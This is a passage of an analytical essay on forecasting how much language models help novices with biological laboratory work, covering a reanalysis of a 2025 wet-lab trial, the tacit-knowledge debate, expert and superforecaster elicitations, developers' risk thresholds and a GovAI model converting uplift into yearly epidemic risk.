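|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 40% | 1% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.4 |
| 60% | 8% | 6 |
| 80% | 33% | 25 |
| 90% | 59% | 45 |

A model that raised success from 30% to 50% at every step would help a great deal, but in a trial of this size, probably only two or three people would finish instead of none. A further rise from 50% to 80% would raise the number of finishers from about two to 25. Someone who tracked only the final result would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though the success rate at each step had improved steadily.

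Steps are rarely equally hard, and the hardest one can limit how many people finish. If four steps each have a 90% success rate and the fifth has 10%, about 7% of people finish. Making the four easier steps perfect raises that only to 10%, while raising the hardest step to 50% brings it to 33%. So it is most useful to know whether a new model helps at the step where most people fail.

### When the steps are not independent

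Multiplying the rates is always correct if each rate is measured only among people who passed the earlier steps. If the rates are measured separately, multiplying them assumes the steps are independent, meaning that people who succeed at one step are no more likely than anyone else to succeed at the next. That is often false, because some people are more careful or more able than others.

Suppose half of a group succeeds at each of five steps 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Treating the steps as independent and using the average success rate of 60% predicts that 8% of the group will finish, but about 30% will, nearly all of them from the stronger half. If a new model raises the weaker half's success rate from 30% to 50%, the average rises to 70% and the prediction doubles to 17%, but the true share rises only from 30% to 31%. Ignoring differences between people can therefore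 make success look too rare and the benefit of a better model look too large.

Dependence between steps can also lower the share of people who finish below the product of the steps' success rates. This can happen when steps compete for the same limited time, because people who spend longer on one have less left for another.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of completing the core sequence as the product of the chances of completing each task. In the trial, the success rates of people with access to models were 69%, 16% and 18%. These multiply to about 2%, which predicts between one and two finishers, but four people finished. The same calculation predicts about one finisher in the control group, where five people finished.

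The trial's rules explain part of the difference. People could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so the product counts the difficulty of cell culture twice. Multiplying only the rates for cloning and virus production gives about two finishers in each group, which is still too few. The rest of the difference may be chance, or the same people may have been good at both tasks. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, which is some evidence of lasting differences between people.

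When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and success at virus production, which gave expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If they had assumed the two were independent, the expected rates would have been about 13% and 31%.

### Where people failed at molecular cloning

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial, using most of this method. They focused on molecular cloning, the only main task on which the model group did slightly worse than the control group. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. They could make both choices at a computer, so a language model should be useful for this part of the task. The notebooks also showed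 what each person had chosen.

By the original count, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as if 44 people had known what to use and then failed at the lab work, which would make practical skill the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including both right and wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had actually used in their last attempt. The result was quite different:

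| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had chosen the wrong materials or method, and 17 had made a choice that could have worked but failed at the bench. Counting only people whose choice could have worked, the success rate for the practical part rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Another 17 people never requested materials, and these counts don't show why.

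The counts also don't prove that a model misled all 31. Some may have ignored good advice or given the model too little information. But other evidence from the trial suggests that the models did mislead people. Hong and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

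These counts cover only people who had models. To learn whether wrong advice left them worse off than the web would have, a forecaster would need the same counts for the control group, where 14 of 76 people completed the task.

### If everyone had received correct advice

If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded in the lab, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have been 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the control group. The uplift ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of the 0.85 found in the trial.

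This estimate is probably too high. It assumes that the 31 people who chose wrongly would have been as good at the lab work as the 29 who chose correctly. But the people who spotted the right materials despite poor advice were probably more careful or more able, so the other 31 would probably have succeeded less often. If those 31 had succeeded half as often as the 29, about 18 people in total would have completed the task.

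Newer models will also make some mistakes, and users will not always follow their correct advice. If a newer model had led 80% of the 31 to the right approach, and those people had succeeded half as often as the 29 did, the total would have been 17 and the uplift ratio about 1.2.

The 41% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 29 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%, which would mean 15 to 36 successes among all 60.

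Other errors make the estimate too low. People who get the right advice in the first week have more time to repeat a failed experiment. If 41% is the success rate over two attempts, for example, a third would raise it to about 55%, assuming each attempt has the same chance of success. A better model might also help some of the 17 people who never requested materials to get started. These effects could offset part of the overestimate, but the trial gives no good way to measure them.

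Doubling success at one task can leave the trial's main result almost unchanged. Even if 25 people had completed cloning, far fewer would have completed the whole core sequence. Better cloning advice could have added at most ten finishers to the model group's four, because only ten other people in that group completed virus production. If the 13 extra cloning successes had been spread evenly among the 65 people who failed at cloning, two of those ten would have succeeded, making six finishers. If the ten had succeeded at the higher rate of 41%, there would have been eight. Those totals are 8% and 10% of the model group, compared with 6.6% of the control group, and neither difference would have been statistically significant in a trial of this size.

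The trial also separated tasks that would depend on each other in a real project. The organisers supplied the DNA for virus production, so a mistake in cloning did not affect that task. Hong and colleagues simplified the cloning task and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A forecast for a complete project would need success rates for those steps too, which this trial can't provide.

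### Asking newer models the same questions

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In their illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right. They also find that the older models did much worse when users wrote poor prompts. They conclude that trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

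That conclusion seems reasonable, and the improvement matters because it is at a step where many people failed. But a comparison like this can exaggerate progress if it includes only questions that the older models got wrong. If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes, the second will correctly answer about 60% of the questions that the first got wrong. On those questions it will look far better, even though the two models are equally good. A fair comparison also includes the questions that the older model answered correctly, because the newer one may fail on some of them.

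A transcript also can't show how the conversation would have gone if the first answer had been better. The participant would have asked different follow-up questions, and new obstacles might have come up later. Researchers can grade a single answer with little effort, but they need new participants to use the newer model to learn whether novices reach the right choice. Such a test would need no laboratory for the part of cloning that people do at a computer, and it could take days instead of weeks.

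Specialised tools may remove some failures before general chatbots do. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors when analysing sequences. A forecaster who tests only chatbots would miss that improvement.

### How much of the barrier is tacit knowledge

The method assumes that better advice cannot remove failures caused by poor handling. Researchers disagree about how many failures are of this kind, as part of a wider dispute about tacit knowledge.

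People who see tacit knowledge as a strong barrier argue that experiments often fail for reasons no written instructions cover. Hindustan Times quotes Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, on how much harder virology is than its written steps suggest. Nobody learns from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time. A novice may not notice a mistake, and a model can't correct one that the user doesn't describe.

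The 2025 trial gives this side some support. Of the 29 people who used the right materials and method, 17 failed. Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, so they did not fail for lack of trying to get help. Between the second and the eighth week, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Participants who uploaded more photographs for the models to examine did no better at cell culture, although the estimate is imprecise. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may work better than text for teaching skills such as judging the health of cells by eye.

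On the other side, Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. Earlier researchers had distinguished knowledge that experts could write down but usually don't, bodily skill such as muscle memory, and knowledge that a team holds collectively. Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn:

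| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, because it often takes years of practice and access to mentors. But they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people can learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and each year about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter iGEM, an international competition in biological engineering. They add that instructions are easy to find and that many protocols still work when people make mistakes.

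The trial also supports this side. More than half of the control group learned to keep cells growing for three rounds using only the web. Hong and colleagues had expected fewer to succeed, because people usually learn the necessary sterile technique and visual judgement from a mentor. In cloning, more people failed because of a wrong choice at the computer than at the bench.

The figures for degrees and competitions are weaker evidence because they show that many people can learn laboratory skills with teachers and colleagues around them, but not that someone working alone and in secret could. The main disagreement is whether a dangerous project needs only the skills at the top of the table or also those at the bottom. Nobody can safely settle that with a public experiment, so both sides rely on expert opinion about the projects.

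The trial was also too short to show whether a barrier takes months or years to overcome. Its 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Jia and colleagues estimate that this is enough time to learn basic manual techniques but may not be enough to learn to carry out a protocol reliably. People who failed at the bench after 156 hours might have succeeded after 500. A longer trial would show whether they keep improving.

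A future trial could also measure how much perfect advice would help, by giving a third group correct instructions, written by a specialist, for the same harmless tasks. If that group did much better than people with models, better models could raise success. If it did no better, the remaining failures would probably come from handling, though a model that answers questions during the work might still help more than a fixed text.

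### Informed and uninformed users

Whether a newer model removes a failure also depends on who asks the question. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, March 2025) suggests that well-informed experts can draw an ability out of a model before other people can. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The study used a then-unpublished technical report on a biological danger, so neither the participants nor the models could look up the answer.

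Twelve people with graduate training in biology had one hour to work out the consequences of a hypothetical scenario from the report. Ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two could use only the web. The group with the model averaged about 28 out of 100, and the two people without it averaged about 43. An old magazine article on the subject scored 36 under the same grading scheme. The model did not lead these experts to the right answer.

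Esvelt, who had helped to write the technical report, then questioned the model himself for 15 minutes and tried not to give anything away. Its summary of that conversation scored 80. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 under the same conditions. From these results he proposes four stages:

| Stage | Who can get a correct answer from the model | Model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, not even an expert who knows the answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
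| 2 | An expert who already knows the answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 3 | An expert who does not know it | None |
| 4 | A person without training | None |

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one question, 12 participants and one informed expert, and the control group had only two people, so the comparison between groups provides almost no evidence. Esvelt acknowledges that he may have unintentionally given the models hints or helped one more than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the grading, scoring a summary it had written itself. Esvelt co-founded SecureBio and had worked with Anthropic on evaluations. The study tested reasoning about a threat and did not test laboratory skill.

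Forecasters can still use the distinction when they put old questions to new models, by asking each question once as a specialist would word it and once in a participant's own words, with the same gaps and misunderstandings. If a model answers correctly only when the question is in the specialist's wording, novices will probably keep failing at that step for now, but a later model may well help them. If it answers both versions correctly, wrong advice is no longer much of an obstacle at that step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that older models did much worse with poor prompts, which suggests that wording matters less for newer models.

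How much warning this gives is unknown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that last year's models correctly answered 40% of the specialist's versions and 15% of the novices' versions, and this year's answer 80% and 40%. Novices would then be about one generation behind the specialist, and a forecaster might expect next year's models to answer about 80% of the novices' versions correctly. But the lag could change from one generation to the next. Esvelt warns that a model could skip a stage, so that an ability no expert could draw out of one generation is available to uninformed experts in the next.

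## Asking experts and forecasters, and checking their record

Extending a trend, fitting a regression and sorting old failures all leave some questions to judgement, such as which curve to trust or how many novices would follow better advice. Expert elicitation uses a set procedure to collect judgements from many people and turn them into numbers. Later events now make it possible to check some of the answers from two surveys on language models and biology.

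### How an elicitation works

Most procedures descend from the Delphi method of the 1960s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between participants. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to estimate how much language models help attackers. An elicitation about uplift could go like this:

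1. The organisers recruit people who know different parts of the problem, such as virologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters.
2. They write questions that have definite answers, each with a date and a rule for settling it.
3. Each participant answers alone. For every quantity, IDEA asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the participant is that the truth lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first helps to reduce overconfidence.
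4. Participants see each other's answers without names and discuss why they differ.
5. Everyone answers again, alone.
6. The organisers combine the second answers, often by taking the median, and report how far apart they were.
7. When the results come in, the organisers score the forecasts.

The median keeps a few extreme answers from dominating. If five people put a risk at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3%, while the mean is about 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% answer. The person who gave that answer may still be right, so decision-makers need to see the spread as well as the median.

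Many of the questions are conditional. The organisers ask how likely an outbreak is, and also how likely it would be if models reached a stated ability, so that a forecast is ready if the ability arrives. These conditional forecasts are easy to misread. Someone who expects an ability in the 2030s and is asked to imagine it in 2026 is also imagining that AI in general has advanced much faster than expected. Their higher risk forecast may include the effects of everything else such a model could do.

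To score a forecast of a quantity, organisers can ask for quantiles, such as a value that the forecaster thinks the result has only a 10% chance of falling below. A common rule for a quantile at level τ is:

loss = τ × (result − forecast) if the result is higher than the forecast

loss = (1 − τ) × (forecast − result) if the result is lower

Lower losses are better. Suppose the result is 5.2%. A forecaster whose 10% quantile was 5% has a loss of 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. A forecaster whose 10% quantile was 20% has a loss of 0.9 × 14.8, or about 13. The second loss is much larger because that forecaster gave a 90% chance that the result would be above 20%.

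No scoring rule can do much to separate good forecasts of very rare events from bad ones. If the yearly risk of a disaster is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the yearly risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence for the lower forecast, so organisers also ask about outcomes that will be known soon, such as test scores and trial results.

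Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys as experts would, which would make it cheap to repeat a survey with every new release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop, reports concern that this approach lacks evidence, and strong interest in testing it. The paper also leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate the probability that a model's ability gives real uplift at one step of a cyberattack, though there is now a little evidence for biology.

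### Risk forecasts that depend on what models can do

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to TIME, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025.

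Participants estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what models could do, some of them with safeguards added. The median expert's answers included these:

| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
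| Models enable half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile, because a high score on a written test shouldn't be more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to make a virus. The gap between the two medians may be noise, but the experts evidently gave the test about as much weight as a proven laboratory ability.

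The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. On the virology test, however, *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 blog post that draws on the study, gives the superforecasters' median as rising from 0.38% to 0.7%. That is less than double, while the experts' forecast rose fivefold. The two groups were closer on a scenario in which models helped novices with laboratory work, planning and getting materials. The experts' forecast rose to 2.3% in that scenario, and the superforecasters' rose to 3%.

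The experts thought safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, lowering their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. But the scenario required developers to keep frontier models' files private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training). It also required major economies to make DNA companies screen customers and orders. These conditions are only partly met in 2026, so the 0.4% doesn't describe the present situation. Open-weight models like Kimi K3 are available to anyone. On screening, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a report in Science that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

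Most participants expected models to reach the abilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040, and most thought models wouldn't match the best virology team until after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second ability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

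Part of this error came from misjudging how capable models already were, rather than how fast they were improving. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 50% higher than the average virologist before the survey began, but SecureBio had not yet published its results. According to TIME, the forecasters didn't know the tests were under way. Showing them current scores at the start would have made the survey a fairer test of how well they could judge the pace of improvement.

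### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The second survey asked about a single experiment, the 2025 trial. Active Site approached the institute in August 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted before seeing the results. The main question was how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

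| Median forecast | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The last two columns are calculated from the medians, so they may not match what a typical respondent believed.

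Chance could explain the error in the forecast for the control group, but not the error in the forecast for people with models. If the true success rate had been 12%, a control group of 76 would have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. If the true rate with models had been 27%, a group of 77 people with models would have had four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, so few successes would have occurred well under 1% of the time.

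The forecasts look less wrong as ratios. The trial's 95% interval for the uplift ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the 2.3 implied by the full sample. Its interval for the difference has an upper limit of 6.9 points, below every forecast in the table. The respondents clearly expected too many extra successes, but the trial had only nine successes, too few to tell whether they were also wrong about how much models would help in proportion.

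### Superforecasters against specialists

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and the virologists were furthest away. That might mean that practice in forecasting is more useful here than knowing virology. Perhaps the virologists overestimated novices because they have forgotten how hard the work was at first. They expected almost a third of novices to succeed with no model and no teacher. Yet they may not have been far wrong about how much models help, since their ratio of 1.3 was the nearest to the trial's and almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks by pooling data across tasks.

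Parry and colleagues warn that the gaps between groups are noisy. They ran four tests comparing one group with others, and none reached significance. The closest compared virologists' answers with everyone else's on the model group's success rate (p = 0.065). These were t-tests, which compare averages, so a few very high answers can distort them and they reveal little about medians. The researchers also resampled the respondents at random many times, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. This is some evidence for that order, but another order is still quite possible.

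They then scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 would have included, on average, about six superforecasters and three virologists. But the 12 questions aren't separate tests of skill, because the answers all depended on how the same novices did in the same laboratory. Anyone who happened to be pessimistic about novices would have done well on most of the questions.

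The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on subjects including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It therefore seems best for a survey on uplift to recruit both groups and report their forecasts separately.

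### How the result changed their views of risk

The second survey also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had best predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices gave a median of 0.18%, and their answers varied about as widely.

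Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecast of the 15 best predictors also fell, from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The range of answers also narrowed a good deal. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that new information built consensus. That may be right, but respondents saw the trial's results and the other forecasts together, so nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from the evidence and how much from moving towards the group. Showing half of the respondents only the results would separate the two effects.

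Comparing the two surveys gives a rough test of the conditional forecasts. In the first, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the best virology team. A model did so in April 2025. In the second survey, which began months later, the median forecast for a similar event in the same year was again 0.3%. If people had raised their forecasts as the first group said they would, the second median would have been much nearer 1.5%.

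The test is imperfect because the second sample had a different mix of people. Some of them may not have known about o3's score, and others may have counted on safeguards. The most likely explanation is still that people react less to an ability once a model has it than they expect to when they imagine it. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the same experts again, which would be a much better check.

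Respondents in the second survey also considered a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of people with models succeeded, their median forecast for the yearly risk of an outbreak was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded while the control group stayed at 5%, it was 0.7%, and if 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. Each extra ten percentage points of laboratory success added about 0.2 percentage points to the forecast. The fivefold increase from 5% to 25% only about doubled it, presumably because respondents thought that an attacker also faces obstacles outside the laboratory. These forecasts are opinions, since nobody has observed how laboratory success affects the risk of an outbreak.

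### Forecasts for a repeat of the trial

Respondents also predicted how people with models would do if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 2030 with the same tasks and number of participants. The median prediction was 7% for 2026 (the middle half of answers ran from 6% to 7.5%) and 11% for 2030 (8% to 15%).

If the control group again succeeded 6.6% of the time, those medians would mean uplift ratios of about 1.06 and 1.7. Both medians are far below the roughly 17% that the model group would need for the 2027 question set out earlier to resolve "yes".

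The forecast for 2026 looks too low. Applying Hong and colleagues' pooled ratio of 1.32 to the control group's success rate gives an estimate of nearly 9% even for the models of mid-2025. Rough calculations from Rodriguez and colleagues' counts suggest that correct advice on molecular cloning alone might have brought the model group to between 8% and 10%. The respondents answered before that reanalysis appeared. They seem to have stayed close to the 5.2% they had just seen, although good or bad luck for a couple of participants could have changed that figure a lot.

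The narrow range for 2026, 6% to 7.5%, shows that respondents agreed with each other, but it doesn't show how far the result could be from their shared guess. In a group of 77, five successes is the only result that falls within that range. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, the trial would produce five successes only 18% of the time, and any number from two to ten would be unsurprising. A forecaster who wants to know how far off the guess could be has to ask each respondent for an interval.

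These forecasts can't be scored until someone repeats the trial.

### Why forecasters missed in opposite directions

People in the first survey expected models to take at least five more years to beat the best virologists on a test, which was too long. Those in the second expected models to help novices in the laboratory far more than they did. These results may mean that forecasters should predict high test scores sooner and less help in the laboratory, but how much they should adjust depends on what caused the errors.

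People may take test scores as a fair guide to practical help. The experts in the first survey treated a test result as about as dangerous as real laboratory skill. By the time of the second survey, anyone following the subject knew that o3 had beaten the virologists, and someone who trusted the test would have expected a lot of help in the laboratory. If people reasoned this way, the surprise about benchmarks helped cause the mistake about the laboratory. This explanation fits both errors, but it's a guess. Asking the same people to predict both test scores and trial results would show whether those who expect the highest scores also expect the most uplift.

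Forecasters may overestimate most effects. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 100 research projects that together received 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with results, people on average predicted larger effects than the researchers found, though the average forecast was still a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. If the same is true of uplift, a forecaster could keep the order of the experts' predictions and shrink them all. The analogy is limited because most social science experiments don't involve eight weeks of laboratory work. A ratio of 2.3 would also have been too low for the computer-based tasks of Zhang and colleagues, where novices with models were about 3.5 times as accurate.

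People also tend to underestimate how quickly success rates fall when several things have to go right. If all three tasks were equally hard and independent, the forecast that 12% of the control group would finish would imply a 49% chance of success at each task, and the actual rate of 6.6% would imply 40%. Overestimating the chance of success at each task by nine points is therefore enough to almost double the final forecast. For people with models, the forecast of 27% implies 65% per task and the result implies 37%, a difference too large to attribute to the effect of multiplication.

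Bad advice probably explains more of it, since many of the failures at molecular cloning began with a wrong choice of materials or method. Few forecasters could have guessed that models that outscored virologists would make such basic mistakes. But 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a forecaster who permanently lowers their estimates of laboratory uplift because of the 2025 result would be correcting for a problem that has been partly fixed.

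Both corrections also rest on very few cases. The first has some support beyond the virology test, since Parry and colleagues mention that benchmark performance has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. The second comes from one trial with one set of tasks, which can't show whether forecasters would also overestimate uplift for experts, for written plans or for teams with more time. According to METR's account, by one of the trial's senior authors, the trial covers a single threat model and may understate what models can do for people who have learned to use them well. For example, 40 per cent of participants with models never uploaded an image.

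METR also argues that the trial was valuable because it surprised people and settled an old disagreement about how well novices do unaided. Forecasters predicting the results of a repeat can now start from a measured success rate, so their errors may be quite different next time.

### When models would cross the developers' thresholds

Individual forecasters also publish dates. *AI and Biological Risk*, written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, gives median dates for four thresholds, two of which correspond to levels in developers' safety policies.

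| Models can help | Median date | Level in developers' policies |
|---|---|---|
| Experts to acquire and use known biological weapons | Already passed | None |
| Novices to acquire and use known biological weapons | Late 2025 | High (OpenAI), CBRN-3 (Anthropic) |
| Experts to develop novel weapons | Late 2026 | Critical (OpenAI), CBRN-4 (Anthropic) |
| Novices to develop novel weapons | Early 2028 | None |

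The date for the third threshold depends partly on METR's time horizons. The author guessed that a model could support advanced research once it reliably completed eight-hour tasks, and extended the trend to estimate a date of about December 2026. METR measures those horizons mainly on software tasks, and the author calls them a very weak proxy for biology.

Whether models have passed the first threshold is still in dispute. The post cites OpenAI's statement that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. But in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic said that two of its older models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not give skilled people real help with dangerous biological research. Both companies may be right, since planning and research are different. Still, Anthropic's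 statement casts some doubt on the forecast, because Sonnet 4.5 is newer than the models that had supposedly already passed the threshold.

Judged by the developers' own decisions, the forecast for the second threshold was about right or a little late. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the novice level, and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI rates its current biology model High. But these decisions are partly precautions. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. If the test is instead whether people do better in a laboratory with a model's help, the 2025 trial doesn't show that the threshold had been crossed, and nobody has tested the models of late 2025 in the same way.

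The third forecast is behind schedule. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. OpenAI rated it High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. The model passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High on three of four tests when the company counted refusals as correct answers, to allow for ability that safety training might hide.

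Three weeks later, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quoted a new exercise from OpenAI. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual restrictions. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is good news, but it is more relevant to the fourth threshold, forecast for early 2028, than to the third. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who was looking for dangerous ideas, whereas a real expert with a specific plan would ask for other kinds of help.

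A median date of late 2026 only means that the author thought the threshold was as likely to be met before then as after, so missing it by a few months would be weak evidence of poor judgement. It may also become hard to tell whether the forecast came true, because the threshold has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Forecasters can make the answer clearer by copying the threshold's wording into the question on the day of the forecast and naming who will judge whether a model has met it.

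## Turning an uplift forecast into a risk estimate and a date for the next trial

The developers' thresholds and the forecasters' dates concern what models can help people do. The resulting harm also depends on things an uplift trial doesn't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack. If a new model doubles novices' success in the laboratory, the risk of an attack may rise by much less, because part of that risk comes from experts who never needed the model. The risk could also more than double if more people try because their odds are better.

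### The GovAI model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, converts test results into a yearly risk. He wrote the report for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. It covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus, and leaves out states, larger groups and other kinds of weapon. The model multiplies six estimates:

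expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- **A** is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money for the equipment.
- **L** is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- **O** is the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police.
- **R** is the share of capable people who would try in a given year.
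- **E** is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people.
- **D** is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

Multiplying A, L and O gives the number of capable people. Righetti considers the evidence fairly good for A and D but poor for L, R and E.

He then imagines a trial in which AI raises the share of STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) who can make a virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the same scenario, models help them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates at 7 out of 9, twice what teams with only the internet scored in 2023. Arrows mark the inputs that he changes:

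| Group | People | Succeed in the laboratory (L) | Get past other obstacles (O) | Try each year (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 per million |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 per million |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |

(Righetti's own table labels O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his results only work if it is the share who get through. His summary also gives 33% in place of 26%.)

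The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, a figure taken from an American government agency, which makes the 12,000 extra deaths equivalent to about $100 billion a year.

Risk rises more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack. In the baseline, about 20,000 biologists could carry out an attack, and at 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.006 attempts a year. STEM graduates add 0.0016 and everyone else 0.0005. With a 20% chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic, the yearly risk comes to 0.16%, close to the published figure. Biologists are only about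 a sixth of the capable people but produce three-quarters of the risk, because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates.

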